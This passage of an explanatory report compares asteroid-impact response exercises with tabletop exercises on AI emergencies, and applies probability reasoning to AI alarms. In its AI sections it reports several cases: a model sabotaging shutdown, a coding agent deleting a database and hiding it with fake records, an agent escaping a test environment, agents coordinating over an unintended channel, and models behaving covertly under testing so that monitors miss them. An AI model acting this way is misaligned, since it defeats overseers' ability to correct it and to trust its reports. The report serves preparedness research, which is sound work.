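NASA said little at first because it didn't want to dramatize a risk that would probably vanish. ESA was "showered with media inquiries", as Moissl put it, and suggested that its European partners stick to the known facts, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. Both agencies published web pages on 29 January and coordinated what they told the press from then on. Reporters most often asked why the impact probability kept changing.

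The risk corridor caused the most trouble. NASA thought a detailed map would be misleading at such a low probability, because it would leave out the much larger region of space where the asteroid could pass safely. So it listed the affected regions in words and asked other organizations not to post corridor maps online. But the orbital data were public, and an amateur used them to draw a fairly accurate map. A newspaper then redrew the map with the corridor crossing several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. Withholding the official map did not keep maps out of the news, and it left editors without a correct one to check against.

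NASA's approval process was another problem. Anyone could read the latest probability on the CNEOS website, yet NASA staff needed their superiors' permission to summarize it in a public statement. ESA released more information somewhat earlier, and a few outlets got the impression that NASA was not engaged. CNEOS suggested approving a standard set of facts in advance, such as the current probability and the asteroid's estimated size.

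Borzych considers the public messaging a success overall, since most of the coverage was accurate and did not exaggerate the danger. The coverage is reasonable evidence of how journalists received the messaging but weaker evidence of how their readers did, because nobody appears to have surveyed readers for the review.

### Did the rehearsals help?

The steps people had practiced went smoothly. IAWN had a template ready for its notice, the recipients recognized it, and SMPAG knew its threshold. Most of the trouble came in parts of the process that the recent exercises had skipped. Their scenarios began with an asteroid that already had everyone's attention, and participants never had to reach a radar operator on holiday or cope with a wildfire.

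This pattern is consistent with rehearsal helping, but it is weak evidence because the people central to the real response would have known the procedures without any exercise. Two of them, Fast and Farnocchia, also presented the fictional asteroid at Stellenbosch. The reactions of officials outside the field would be a fairer test, but the threat ended before they had to do much.

Comparison with the past doesn't show how much the exercises helped either. In 2004 the impact probability for the asteroid Apophis reached almost 3%, and the alert lasted only a few days before astronomers found Apophis in older images. Micheli and colleagues describe a far better organized community in 2025, but by then astronomers also had better telescopes and software, and two international bodies that did not exist in 2004. Borzych credits the success to funding, technology and coordination and does not try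 to isolate the effect of exercises.

### The Moon

After astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth, there was still a small chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, which CNEOS estimated at 4.3% in June 2025. A lunar impact could have endangered satellites and any astronauts on the Moon. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defense office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts, and the rehearsed thresholds did not cover them.

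Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032, but the Webb telescope detected it on 18 and 26 February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculate that it will pass 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center, give or take 800. They also rule out any impact on Earth for the next 100 years. ESA announced the result in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

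The old figure still appeared in the news after the announcement. On 28 September 2026, the news site bdnews24.com published *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026), which gave the chance of a lunar impact as 4.3% and reported that Webb would try to observe the asteroid before 2028. Webb had done so seven months earlier.

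## How AI emergencies have been rehearsed so far

Exercises on AI emergencies are recent, and no single agency is in charge of them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held its first in June 2024. RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, has produced many of the exercises published since then. It writes its own scenarios and invites officials and analysts to play the decision-makers. Other think tanks have held a few exercises, and AI companies run their own in private.

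### CISA's exercises and the playbook

CISA brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour exercise. Participants worked through how their organizations would share information and coordinate a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted a second exercise. Companies, federal agencies and international participants took part in the series, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

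CISA wanted the exercises to help it write a playbook for AI security incidents. The first one also helped the agency identify the right contacts at private companies, according to Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together*. Knowing whom to contact matters in planetary defense too. In the case of asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, nobody alerted the radar operators in time.

CISA (2025) released the playbook on 14 January 2025, seven months after the first exercise. It covers how companies and agencies can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply to that information, and what CISA does after receiving it. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly.

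AI planners therefore have at least the beginnings of a notification procedure. But under the playbook each company decides whether to report an incident, whereas IAWN has a fixed threshold for warning governments. The first exercise was about a security incident, so it probably did little to test what happens when a developer loses control of its own system.

### A suspected loss of control at a developer

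A simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 came closer to that problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players took the roles of US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and of foreign governments including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, one of the companies building the most advanced systems. They then learned of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and signs that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

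The institute, a US think tank, concluded that current crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations they had faced, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

The simulation provides thin evidence. The institute held it alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium and described it in a short web post that omits the number of players, the simulation's length and the players' decisions. The scenario also combined several crises, so it is hard to tell whether the players struggled with the suspected loss of control or with the other crises. NASA's 2024 exercise avoided this problem by keeping to a single set of facts.

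### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The most fully documented loss-of-control exercise is RAND's "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

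The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the United States. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. An expert briefed the players, who discussed their options and recommended a response.

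The second turn took place a week later. The players learned that the attackers were AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

Players in every run tried to work out who had carried out the first attack, because their preferred responses were incompatible:

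- If China was behind it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI agent was behind it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

In RAND's scenario, a wrong guess about who was responsible could have led the United States to mobilize against a country whose help it urgently needed. Asteroid exercises have no real equivalent. Officials who don't know how large an asteroid is may evacuate too many people or too few, but they are still preparing for the same kind of disaster. The RAND players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating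 data centers that might be compromised.

All four groups also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to disconnect, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's categories, which were too broad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. When reviewing what the government could have done before the crisis, two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems such switches might create.

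The players had even less to work with in the second turn. Every group wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, but they were unsure how to do any of it. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed to organize a response. Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree whether to encourage people to destroy robots themselves. All four said that cooperation with China would be vital and that having a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis would help.

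### How much the RAND results show

Four groups with different members raised many of the same problems, which suggests they were not peculiar to one set of players. But all four faced essentially the same scenario, which RAND wrote to draw out these kinds of needs. Players who are asked what they wish they had will always produce a list, and these players did not have to give anything up for the items on theirs. Smith and colleagues do not rank all the capabilities or estimate what they would cost.

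The second turn may also have been too severe to be useful. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely. This situation is close to what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control. The first turn was probably more instructive, because officials still had real choices and too little information to make them confidently.

RAND may improve the test in future runs by giving players some of the abilities that earlier groups lacked, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If players then made better decisions, that would be stronger evidence that the capability is worth building than another group asking for it.

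Robot Insurgency is one scenario in a much larger program. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. The published reports include *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and one on biological misuse.

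### Misuse: an engineered virus and a hijacked model

The biological scenario, "Viral Uplift", had more runs than Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

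The players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether it was better to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help against any new virus, whether or not anybody had used AI to make it, so governments can fund it without first settling the argument about AI. In that respect it resembles the no-regret steps in Robot Insurgency.

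*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as Cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

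The government backing is a clever detail because ministers would have to consider restricting a project they had supported. NASA has no such conflict when it warns about an asteroid, but European governments that fund their own AI models might well have one.

*AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and Cabinet. People from government, universities and business took part. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for a different purpose, to help work out a plausible story.

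### What AI companies rehearse in private

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are preparing for the public and political backlash that would follow an AI catastrophe, according to the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 9 October 2026). The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could come from AI agents escaping a company's test environment or from a person misusing a model that is already available. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

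The planning involves working through worst cases, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies want to influence the laws politicians would propose after a disaster. They expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, but find this difficult because anyone can already download many capable models.

OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said it does not consider these scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not report any exercise's participants, length or findings, and OpenAI's statement does not confirm the political purpose Axios described. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) dismisses the companies' predictions as a repeat of 30 years of exaggerated warnings about cyberattacks.

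The secrecy matters for government planning because, in many AI emergencies, the developer would have the most direct means of stopping its system. Officials designing an exercise need to know whether a company has practiced shutting down a system and notifying the government, or has mostly practiced dealing with Congress afterward. The public account contains far more about dealing with Congress.

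### Government exercises and plans in 2026

Governments now have real AI incidents to work from, although none was a catastrophe. In *Artificial intelligence update*, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about several cases from that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended to create.

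All of these incidents began in testing or development, and Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the first sign of trouble is a deadly attack on a city. A real loss of control might begin with an engineer noticing something odd in a test, long before ministers had any reason to meet. An exercise that starts with the ministers' meeting leaves out the period when the system would be easiest to stop.

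The UK has committed £115 million to two programs, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. On 12 October, Narayan announced further work on the response capability (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Officials are still working out how to respond, and no UK government exercise on loss of control appears to be public yet.

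In 2027, the government plans to hold the biggest home defense exercise for decades, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, which will involve ministers and hundreds of officials over several days (Defence Online, 2026). It will test preparations for hybrid attacks, in which an enemy combines methods such as sabotage and cyberattacks without openly going to war. The scenario could include attackers who use AI, but loss of control of an AI system with no attacker involved would not fit the announced subject.

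In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives faced AI-enabled cyberattacks in a tabletop exercise (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan, with simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. AI was one of the enemy's weapons in a fairly familiar kind of conflict. No federal exercise centered on an AI emergency appears to have become public since CISA's two exercises.

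### AI and asteroid exercises compared

Independent researchers write most of the published AI scenarios, so companies do not have to describe failures of their own products. As a result, officials do not practice with the people who would brief them in a real emergency, probably staff from the developer and the intelligence agencies. Officials in the asteroid exercises do get that practice. The AI scenarios are also harder to check than an asteroid's orbit, because nobody can calculate whether rogue agents would take over factories within a week.

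The choice of players is a more serious weakness. In NASA's exercises, officials mostly spoke for their own agencies, so they could discover gaps in their own plans. RAND counts 50 players across its four Robot Insurgency runs, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts. One run had a single official among 12 players, while another consisted entirely of officials. An analyst playing the Treasury Secretary can suggest sensible policies but can't reveal whether the Treasury has a procedure for carrying them out.

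RAND's breakdown also has no category for AI company staff, although the players concluded that they would need those companies' help. CISA's exercises did better here because industry took part. The officials in the European sessions were suitably senior, but they were playing ministers, so the sessions could not show how the ministers themselves would react.

Most of these exercises advance time only in large steps. Robot Insurgency jumps forward a week between its turns, much as the 2022 asteroid exercise jumped between dates. The jump lets players see that their first guess about the attacker may have been wrong. But RAND writes the second turn in advance, so a group that isolates data centers immediately and a group that waits will both find that the agents have spread around the world. The exercise therefore can't show whether acting quickly would have helped, which is one of the main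 things an AI response plan needs to establish.

Foreign participation has been uneven. CISA's exercise included international participants, as did the 2024 asteroid exercise, but Smith and colleagues list no foreign officials among those invited to Robot Insurgency. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted China's cooperation, but no one present could say whether China would give it. The European sessions presented one scenario to three governments separately, so their responses can be compared, but the sessions can't test whether the governments could work together.

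RAND's Robot Insurgency report describes the players and the method, and notes whether a concern came up in all four runs or only some. This makes its conclusions far easier for outsiders to check than those of the Institute for Security and Technology. The companies have released nothing comparable.

RAND cannot order anyone to act on its findings. NASA and FEMA, by contrast, are responsible for many of the procedures tested in the exercises they sponsor. In 2024 they checked their progress on the gaps found in 2022. No sponsor of an AI exercise appears to have published a similar check. CISA came closest by turning its two exercises into a playbook.

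## Estimating a threat while the evidence changes

In every run of Robot Insurgency, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, but nobody could tell them how likely each answer was. Officials in an asteroid exercise start with a probability of impact, which astronomers calculate from measurements and the laws of motion. Astronomers revise it when new measurements arrive, and they can estimate beforehand how much the next ones are likely to change it. Nobody can do all of this for an AI emergency, but parts of the method would still help.

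### Counting possible paths

Every telescope measurement contains a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the same measurements. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) describes how monitoring centers handle this. They sample orbits that fit, project each one forward in time and check whether it hits Earth. The impact probability is the share of possible orbits that do, with likelier orbits counting for more.

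B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* estimates a 1.5% probability that the asteroid will hit Earth. The foundation used open-source software to sample 10,000 possible paths, and 150 of them hit Earth.

The asteroid follows one path, so the impact probability describes what astronomers know about that path. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact by 2024 YR4 because its experts had determined the asteroid's future position more precisely, not because its orbit had shifted.

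Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give each measurement. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025), in *Reweighting the Observations*, point out that the reliability of a calculated orbit depends strongly on these weights. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) tests one alternative on 2024 YR4, discarding any measurement that missed the fitted orbit by more than three times its expected error. Such choices help explain why the three centers' estimates for 2024 YR4 differed so much in January 2025.

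### Why the probability often rises before it falls

The possible positions of an asteroid on the impact date usually form a long, thin band, so a one-dimensional example captures most of what happens. Suppose the positions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the predicted position, and Earth's center lies 5 Earth radii away from it. Earth then covers the stretch from 4 to 6 radii. The impact probability is

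P = Φ(6/σ) − Φ(4/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation in Earth radii, a measure of how widely the positions spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below z standard deviations above its center. The table shows what happens as better measurements shrink σ while the predicted position stays fixed. For comparison, the last column puts Earth exactly at the predicted position.

| Standard deviation (Earth radii) | Earth 5 radii from the prediction | Earth at the predicted position |
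|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 68% |

At 50 radii, the possible paths spread so widely that few of them meet Earth. Better measurements eliminate the distant paths first, so a larger share of the remaining paths meets Earth. ESA (2025) gave this explanation on 18 February 2025, when its estimate of the impact probability for 2024 YR4 reached 2.8%. The probability peaks when the standard deviation is about equal to the distance between Earth and the predicted position. After that, Earth lies in the tail of the distribution and the probability collapses, sometimes quickly. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, observations from a single telescope halved the probability for 2024 YR4 the day after it peaked.

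The two columns are almost the same at first. An official who sees the probability of impact rise from 1.6% to 7% knows the asteroid deserves attention, but can't yet tell whether it will hit or narrowly miss.

The chance of a lunar impact also rose before it fell. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put it at 0.8%, and it later rose to 4.3%. Based on de Wit and colleagues' figures, the Moon's surface is now about 26 standard deviations from the asteroid's predicted path.

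### Why nobody should expect a rise

In practice, the predicted position also moves. If new measurements cut the standard deviation in the example from 50 radii to 10, the predicted position will typically shift by tens of radii. The impact probability then rises in only about 28% of cases and falls below 0.1% in more than half of all cases, while its average over all possible shifts stays at 1.6%.

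On average, new evidence leaves a well-calibrated probability unchanged. Well-calibrated means that events given a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time. If 100 asteroids each have a 3% chance of impact, the probability eventually falls to zero for about 97 of them and rises to 100% for about three, so the average is still 3%. If astronomers had good reason to expect a higher figure next week, they should already have raised this week's.

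ESA called the rise in 2024 YR4's impact probability "an expected result", and D'Abramo describes a rise followed by a fall as typical. This is true of asteroids that stay on the risk lists for a while. But asteroids whose probability immediately drops attract little attention, so people mostly remember those whose probability rose first.

Because a calibrated probability has no drift, its chance of ever reaching a higher level can't exceed its current value divided by that level. A probability of 0.5%, for example, has at most an even chance of reaching 1%. In mid-January, Farnocchia forecast a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%, which is consistent only with a current estimate of at least 0.7%. According to Borzych, CNEOS's estimate was only 0.55% on 21 January. If it was no higher when Farnocchia made the forecast, either the forecast was too high or the estimate was too low,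 even though the probability did later pass 1%.

D'Abramo thinks early alarms deserve much less weight than their probabilities suggest. He divides the number of asteroids of a given size that hit Earth by the number that appear on the risk lists. For asteroids about 300 meters across, the result is less than one in a million, whereas in 2004 the monitoring centers gave Apophis a 1 in 38 chance of impact. The ratio fairly describes an average entry on the list, but most entries have tiny probabilities, so applying it to Apophis ignores the measurements that set Apophis apart.

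Farnocchia's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* makes better use of the long-run record. Asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 hit Earth about once every 5,000 years. If 1% estimates are accurate, there should be about 100 such alarms for every impact, or one alarm every 50 years. This assumes that astronomers find every impactor in advance, but it lets them notice if 1% alarms become suspiciously common.

### Knowing when the next evidence is due

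Astronomers know when an asteroid will be visible and roughly how accurate their telescopes are, so they can simulate future measurements. At IAWN's meeting on 4 February 2025, Farnocchia presented a set of possible futures for 2024 YR4. In the worst of them, the impact probability rose above 20%, but it was most likely to fall below 0.1%. IAWN later published a plot comparing the actual probability over time with the models, so others can check how accurate the simulations were.

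These forecasts can extend for years. Micheli and colleagues calculated that ground-based telescopes could next see 2024 YR4 in July 2028 and that it would be much brighter by December. Astronomers could predict where the asteroid would be in the sky during the Webb observations of February 2026 to within about 0.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A measurement accurate to 0.05 arcseconds would be 14 times finer, so they could be confident that it would greatly narrow the range of possible positions, but they could not tell whether it would raise or lower the probability of impact.

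### Size and damage are separate questions

In 2024, NASA's facilitators reminded participants that telescopes narrow down where an asteroid would hit much better than how much damage it would do. A small, bright asteroid and a large, dark one can look the same through an ordinary telescope.

The first official size range for 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 meters. Because volume grows with the cube of the width, an asteroid at the top of that range would have about 11 times the volume of one at the bottom. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that specialists could not yet narrow the range and expected Webb, which observes in infrared, to measure the diameter to within about 10%. Webb came close to that precision, but not until 26 March, a month after the all-clear. Even then, the asteroid's mass and internal structure remained uncertain.

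AI responders should keep the same two questions separate. Investigators might be able to prove from server logs that a system had copied itself to outside computers, but not know what harm it could do there. In a misuse case, they might fully understand a piece of malware but not know how many hospitals it had reached. A single "risk level" would hide which question they still needed to investigate.

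### Indicators in place of an orbit

Nobody can list everything an AI system might do over the next week and count the share of cases that end in disaster. The closest substitute is "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts the method to AI.

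They define an indicator as a behavior that could signal progress toward a loss of control, and an indication as documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. Resisting shutdown is an indicator, for example. An indication of it came from Palisade Research, whose experimenters found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The authors propose seven indicators:

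- Scheming: covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or working on human operators to gain access.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: obtaining tools, permissions or data beyond what the operators allowed.
- Goal misgeneralization: learning a goal that works in training but is the wrong one elsewhere.
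- Model and behavior drift: gradually losing safe behavior after release.

Some of these would be much easier to use in an emergency than others. Unauthorized resource acquisition leaves traces, such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests, that an engineer can look for within minutes. Establishing that a system is scheming requires someone to work out its goals.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a warning scale. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the behaviors. At level 1 they appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated incidents during real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5 the controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

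The paper does not state a current level, although it reports that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere. In one of its cases, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 and created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. Under the paper's definitions, an incident like that in real use means at least level 2.

The scale cannot replace an impact probability, because it summarizes what people have seen across AI systems in general, while responders need an estimate for one system on a given day. The rating also depends heavily on where the behavior occurred. The agent that broke out of an isolated test environment in the summer of 2026 might count only toward level 1 because the incident began in testing, even though it was arguably more worrying than many mishaps in real use.

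### How much one alarm should change an estimate

Planners can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose that of 10,000 suspicious episodes at AI companies, 100, or 1%, are real losses of control, and that an indicator fires in 80% of those cases and 5% of the other 9,900. It will then fire in 80 real cases and 495 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

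If a second indicator is equally accurate and independent of the first, both would fire in 64 of the real cases and about 25 of the false ones. Seeing both fire would therefore raise the probability to 72%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because both alarms might come from the same faulty logging software or from one harmless update that made the system behave oddly. If the second alarm always follows the first, the probability stays at 14%. If it follows in half of the false alarms, the probability rises only to 21%. Responders who see two warnings therefore need to check whether one cause could have produced both, which is hard to do during an emergency.

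An AI system might also hide the behavior people are monitoring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that advanced models often recognized tests and behaved covertly less often when they did. Suppose that, because a system hides its behavior, the indicator fires in only 10% of real cases, while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. An alarm then raises the probability from 1% to only 2%.

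The absence of an alarm also becomes almost no evidence of safety, though it might still reassure staff. It would have cut the probability from 1% to 0.2% with the original indicator, but with the hidden behavior it cuts it only to 0.95%.

Astronomers also have to interpret searches that find nothing, although asteroids don't hide. Micheli and colleagues describe four telescope images from September 2016 that covered about 30% of the area where 2024 YR4 could have been, including the part where it would have been if it were going to hit Earth. Several people searched the images and found nothing. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to appear, so its absence did not rule out an impact. In 2021, astronomers had agreed on a protocol for deciding when a failure to see an asteroid counts as evidence.

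AI planners could adapt this protocol. Before taking a lack of alerts as evidence that a behavior is absent, a company would have to show that its monitor would probably have caught the behavior. It could plant examples of the behavior and count how many the monitor detects. This test would still overstate the monitor's detection rate if a real system's behavior were better hidden than the planted examples.

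### Where would the numbers come from?

The 1%, 80% and 5% in these examples are invented, and a real response team would struggle to replace them with measured values. Companies can estimate a monitor's false alarm rate by running it during ordinary operations, but they have no set of confirmed, serious losses of control to measure how often it detects one.

The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the original indicator gave false alarms in 1% of cases instead of 5%, a single alarm would mean a 45% chance of a real emergency. If it gave them in 20% of cases, the chance would be 4%. Some of the proposed indicators probably do give frequent false alarms. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure computer code as a sign of goal misgeneralization and cite an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated files. A sign that common is weak evidence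 that a system is escaping control.

People will also start with different estimates of how likely an emergency is. Someone who thinks that one episode in 1,000 is real should move to 1.6% after the first alarm, while someone who starts at 10% should move to 64%. Both have followed the rule correctly. Officials who hear only the final figures may think the experts disagree about the alarm, when they disagree about how common such emergencies are.

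Misuse is somewhat easier to estimate because security agencies have records of many past cyberattacks. They can use these records to judge how often a sign accompanies a real attack, at least until AI changes how attackers work. However, human attackers also hide, and may know which signs defenders look for.

### What AI planners can use

Estimates in an AI emergency can also be given as ranges, but they should include the assumptions behind each end. The range for an asteroid's size comes from measurements and the known properties of other asteroids, whereas much of the range in an AI emergency will come from disagreement between people. "Between 2% and 14%, depending on whether the system can hide this behavior" is more useful to an official than "8%" because the stated assumption shows what to investigate next.

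AI incident planners could also copy the use of independent teams, provided the teams write down their estimates before comparing them. The three asteroid centers had agreed beforehand that they should all pass 1% at the same time, so when they did in January 2025, it was weaker evidence than three separate calculations would have been. Their underlying results were still close, and Borzych reports that Japan's space agency got similar, slightly lower figures with its own software. AI teams using different methods would probably disagree much more, and officials should see both the original estimates and the reasons for any later agreement.

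Announcing when new evidence is due may be the most useful practice. Suppose responders think there is a 14% chance that a system has copied itself to outside computers, and they expect to finish examining the network logs by six o'clock. They think the logs would show suspicious traffic in 90% of cases where a system had copied itself and 5% of cases where it had not. They can then tell officials that there is a 17% chance the estimate will rise to about 75%, and an 83% chance it will fall below 2%. Officials could weigh what they would learn by waiting against the harm the system might do before six.

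These forecasts would be less dependable than astronomers' because an asteroid stays on its path between observations, while an AI system or a human attacker could spread to other systems or delete logs during the investigation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems may act faster than people can respond and that a loss of control could take a form nobody has anticipated. A list of indicators would not cover an unanticipated form, so responders should leave some probability for causes they have not thought of.

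A single calculated probability, such as the 72% chance of impact in the 2024 asteroid exercise, would not suit an AI exercise. Astronomers can defend such a figure because they know how gravity moves an asteroid, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of how an advanced system will behave in a new situation. Announcing a 72% chance of loss of control would accustom officials to a precision they won't get in a real emergency. They would get better practice from two conflicting estimates and the time of the next log report.

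## Alert thresholds and decisions made under uncertainty

Even with an estimate of the risk, officials need to know how high it must be before they act. Planetary defense agencies partly settled this in advance by agreeing on thresholds for warning governments and starting to plan. AI developers also have reporting rules, but most apply only after serious harm.

### The asteroid thresholds

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) explains three thresholds, including IAWN's 1% threshold for warning governments. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) adds benchmarks for US space missions.

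| Step | Impact probability | Asteroid size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Planning on the ground begins | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| US considers a reconnaissance mission | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years, with time to fly the mission |
| US considers a mission to prevent the impact | Over 10% | Depends on expected damage | Within 50 years |

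SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarming people and warning them too late. It also wanted a number that governments and the public could understand. Each size limit has an equivalent brightness, so astronomers can apply the thresholds before they have measured an asteroid's size. This was useful for 2024 YR4, whose size remained uncertain throughout the alert.

The US benchmark for reconnaissance is low because such a mission resembles the science missions the United States flies anyway. Scientists would still learn something from the mission if the asteroid turned out to be harmless.

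A prevention mission has to pass more tests. It must be technically feasible and much more likely to lower the impact probability than to raise it. Waiting for a better estimate would have to substantially reduce the chance of success. The impact would also have to kill about 100 or more people in the United States despite evacuation, or cost the country more than the mission would.

The National Science and Technology Council estimated that a prevention mission would cost roughly $400 million to $800 million. An impact like the one at Chelyabinsk, which did about $33 million of damage, would not justify a mission. A 50-meter asteroid over a populated part of the United States probably would, as would a 300-meter one anywhere in the world. The council set no benchmark for lesser impacts that would harm only other countries, and recommended consulting international partners instead.

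The cost test is weak because it compares the price of the mission with the damage from an impact as if the impact were certain. A $600 million mission could pass the test because an impact would cause $700 million in damage. But if the asteroid had only a 10% chance of hitting, the mission would prevent at most $70 million of damage on average.

### What the thresholds left open in 2024

The fictional asteroid in the 2024 exercise had a 72% chance of impact and had crossed every threshold in the table. Participants therefore knew that it was time to plan missions, but the guidance gave them no method for choosing one. NASA reports that both the participants and the senior leaders noticed the lack of an easy decision tree. They had three courses of action:

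- Wait until November 2024, when telescopes could observe the asteroid again.
- Start a US flyby mission immediately, for about $200 million to $400 million. A launch in November 2025 would reach the asteroid in July 2027. If engineers needed longer, a launch in September 2027 would reach it in July 2028.
- Start a rendezvous mission immediately, for $800 million to $1 billion. For another $200 million to $300 million, NASA could later decide to equip the same spacecraft to deflect the asteroid.

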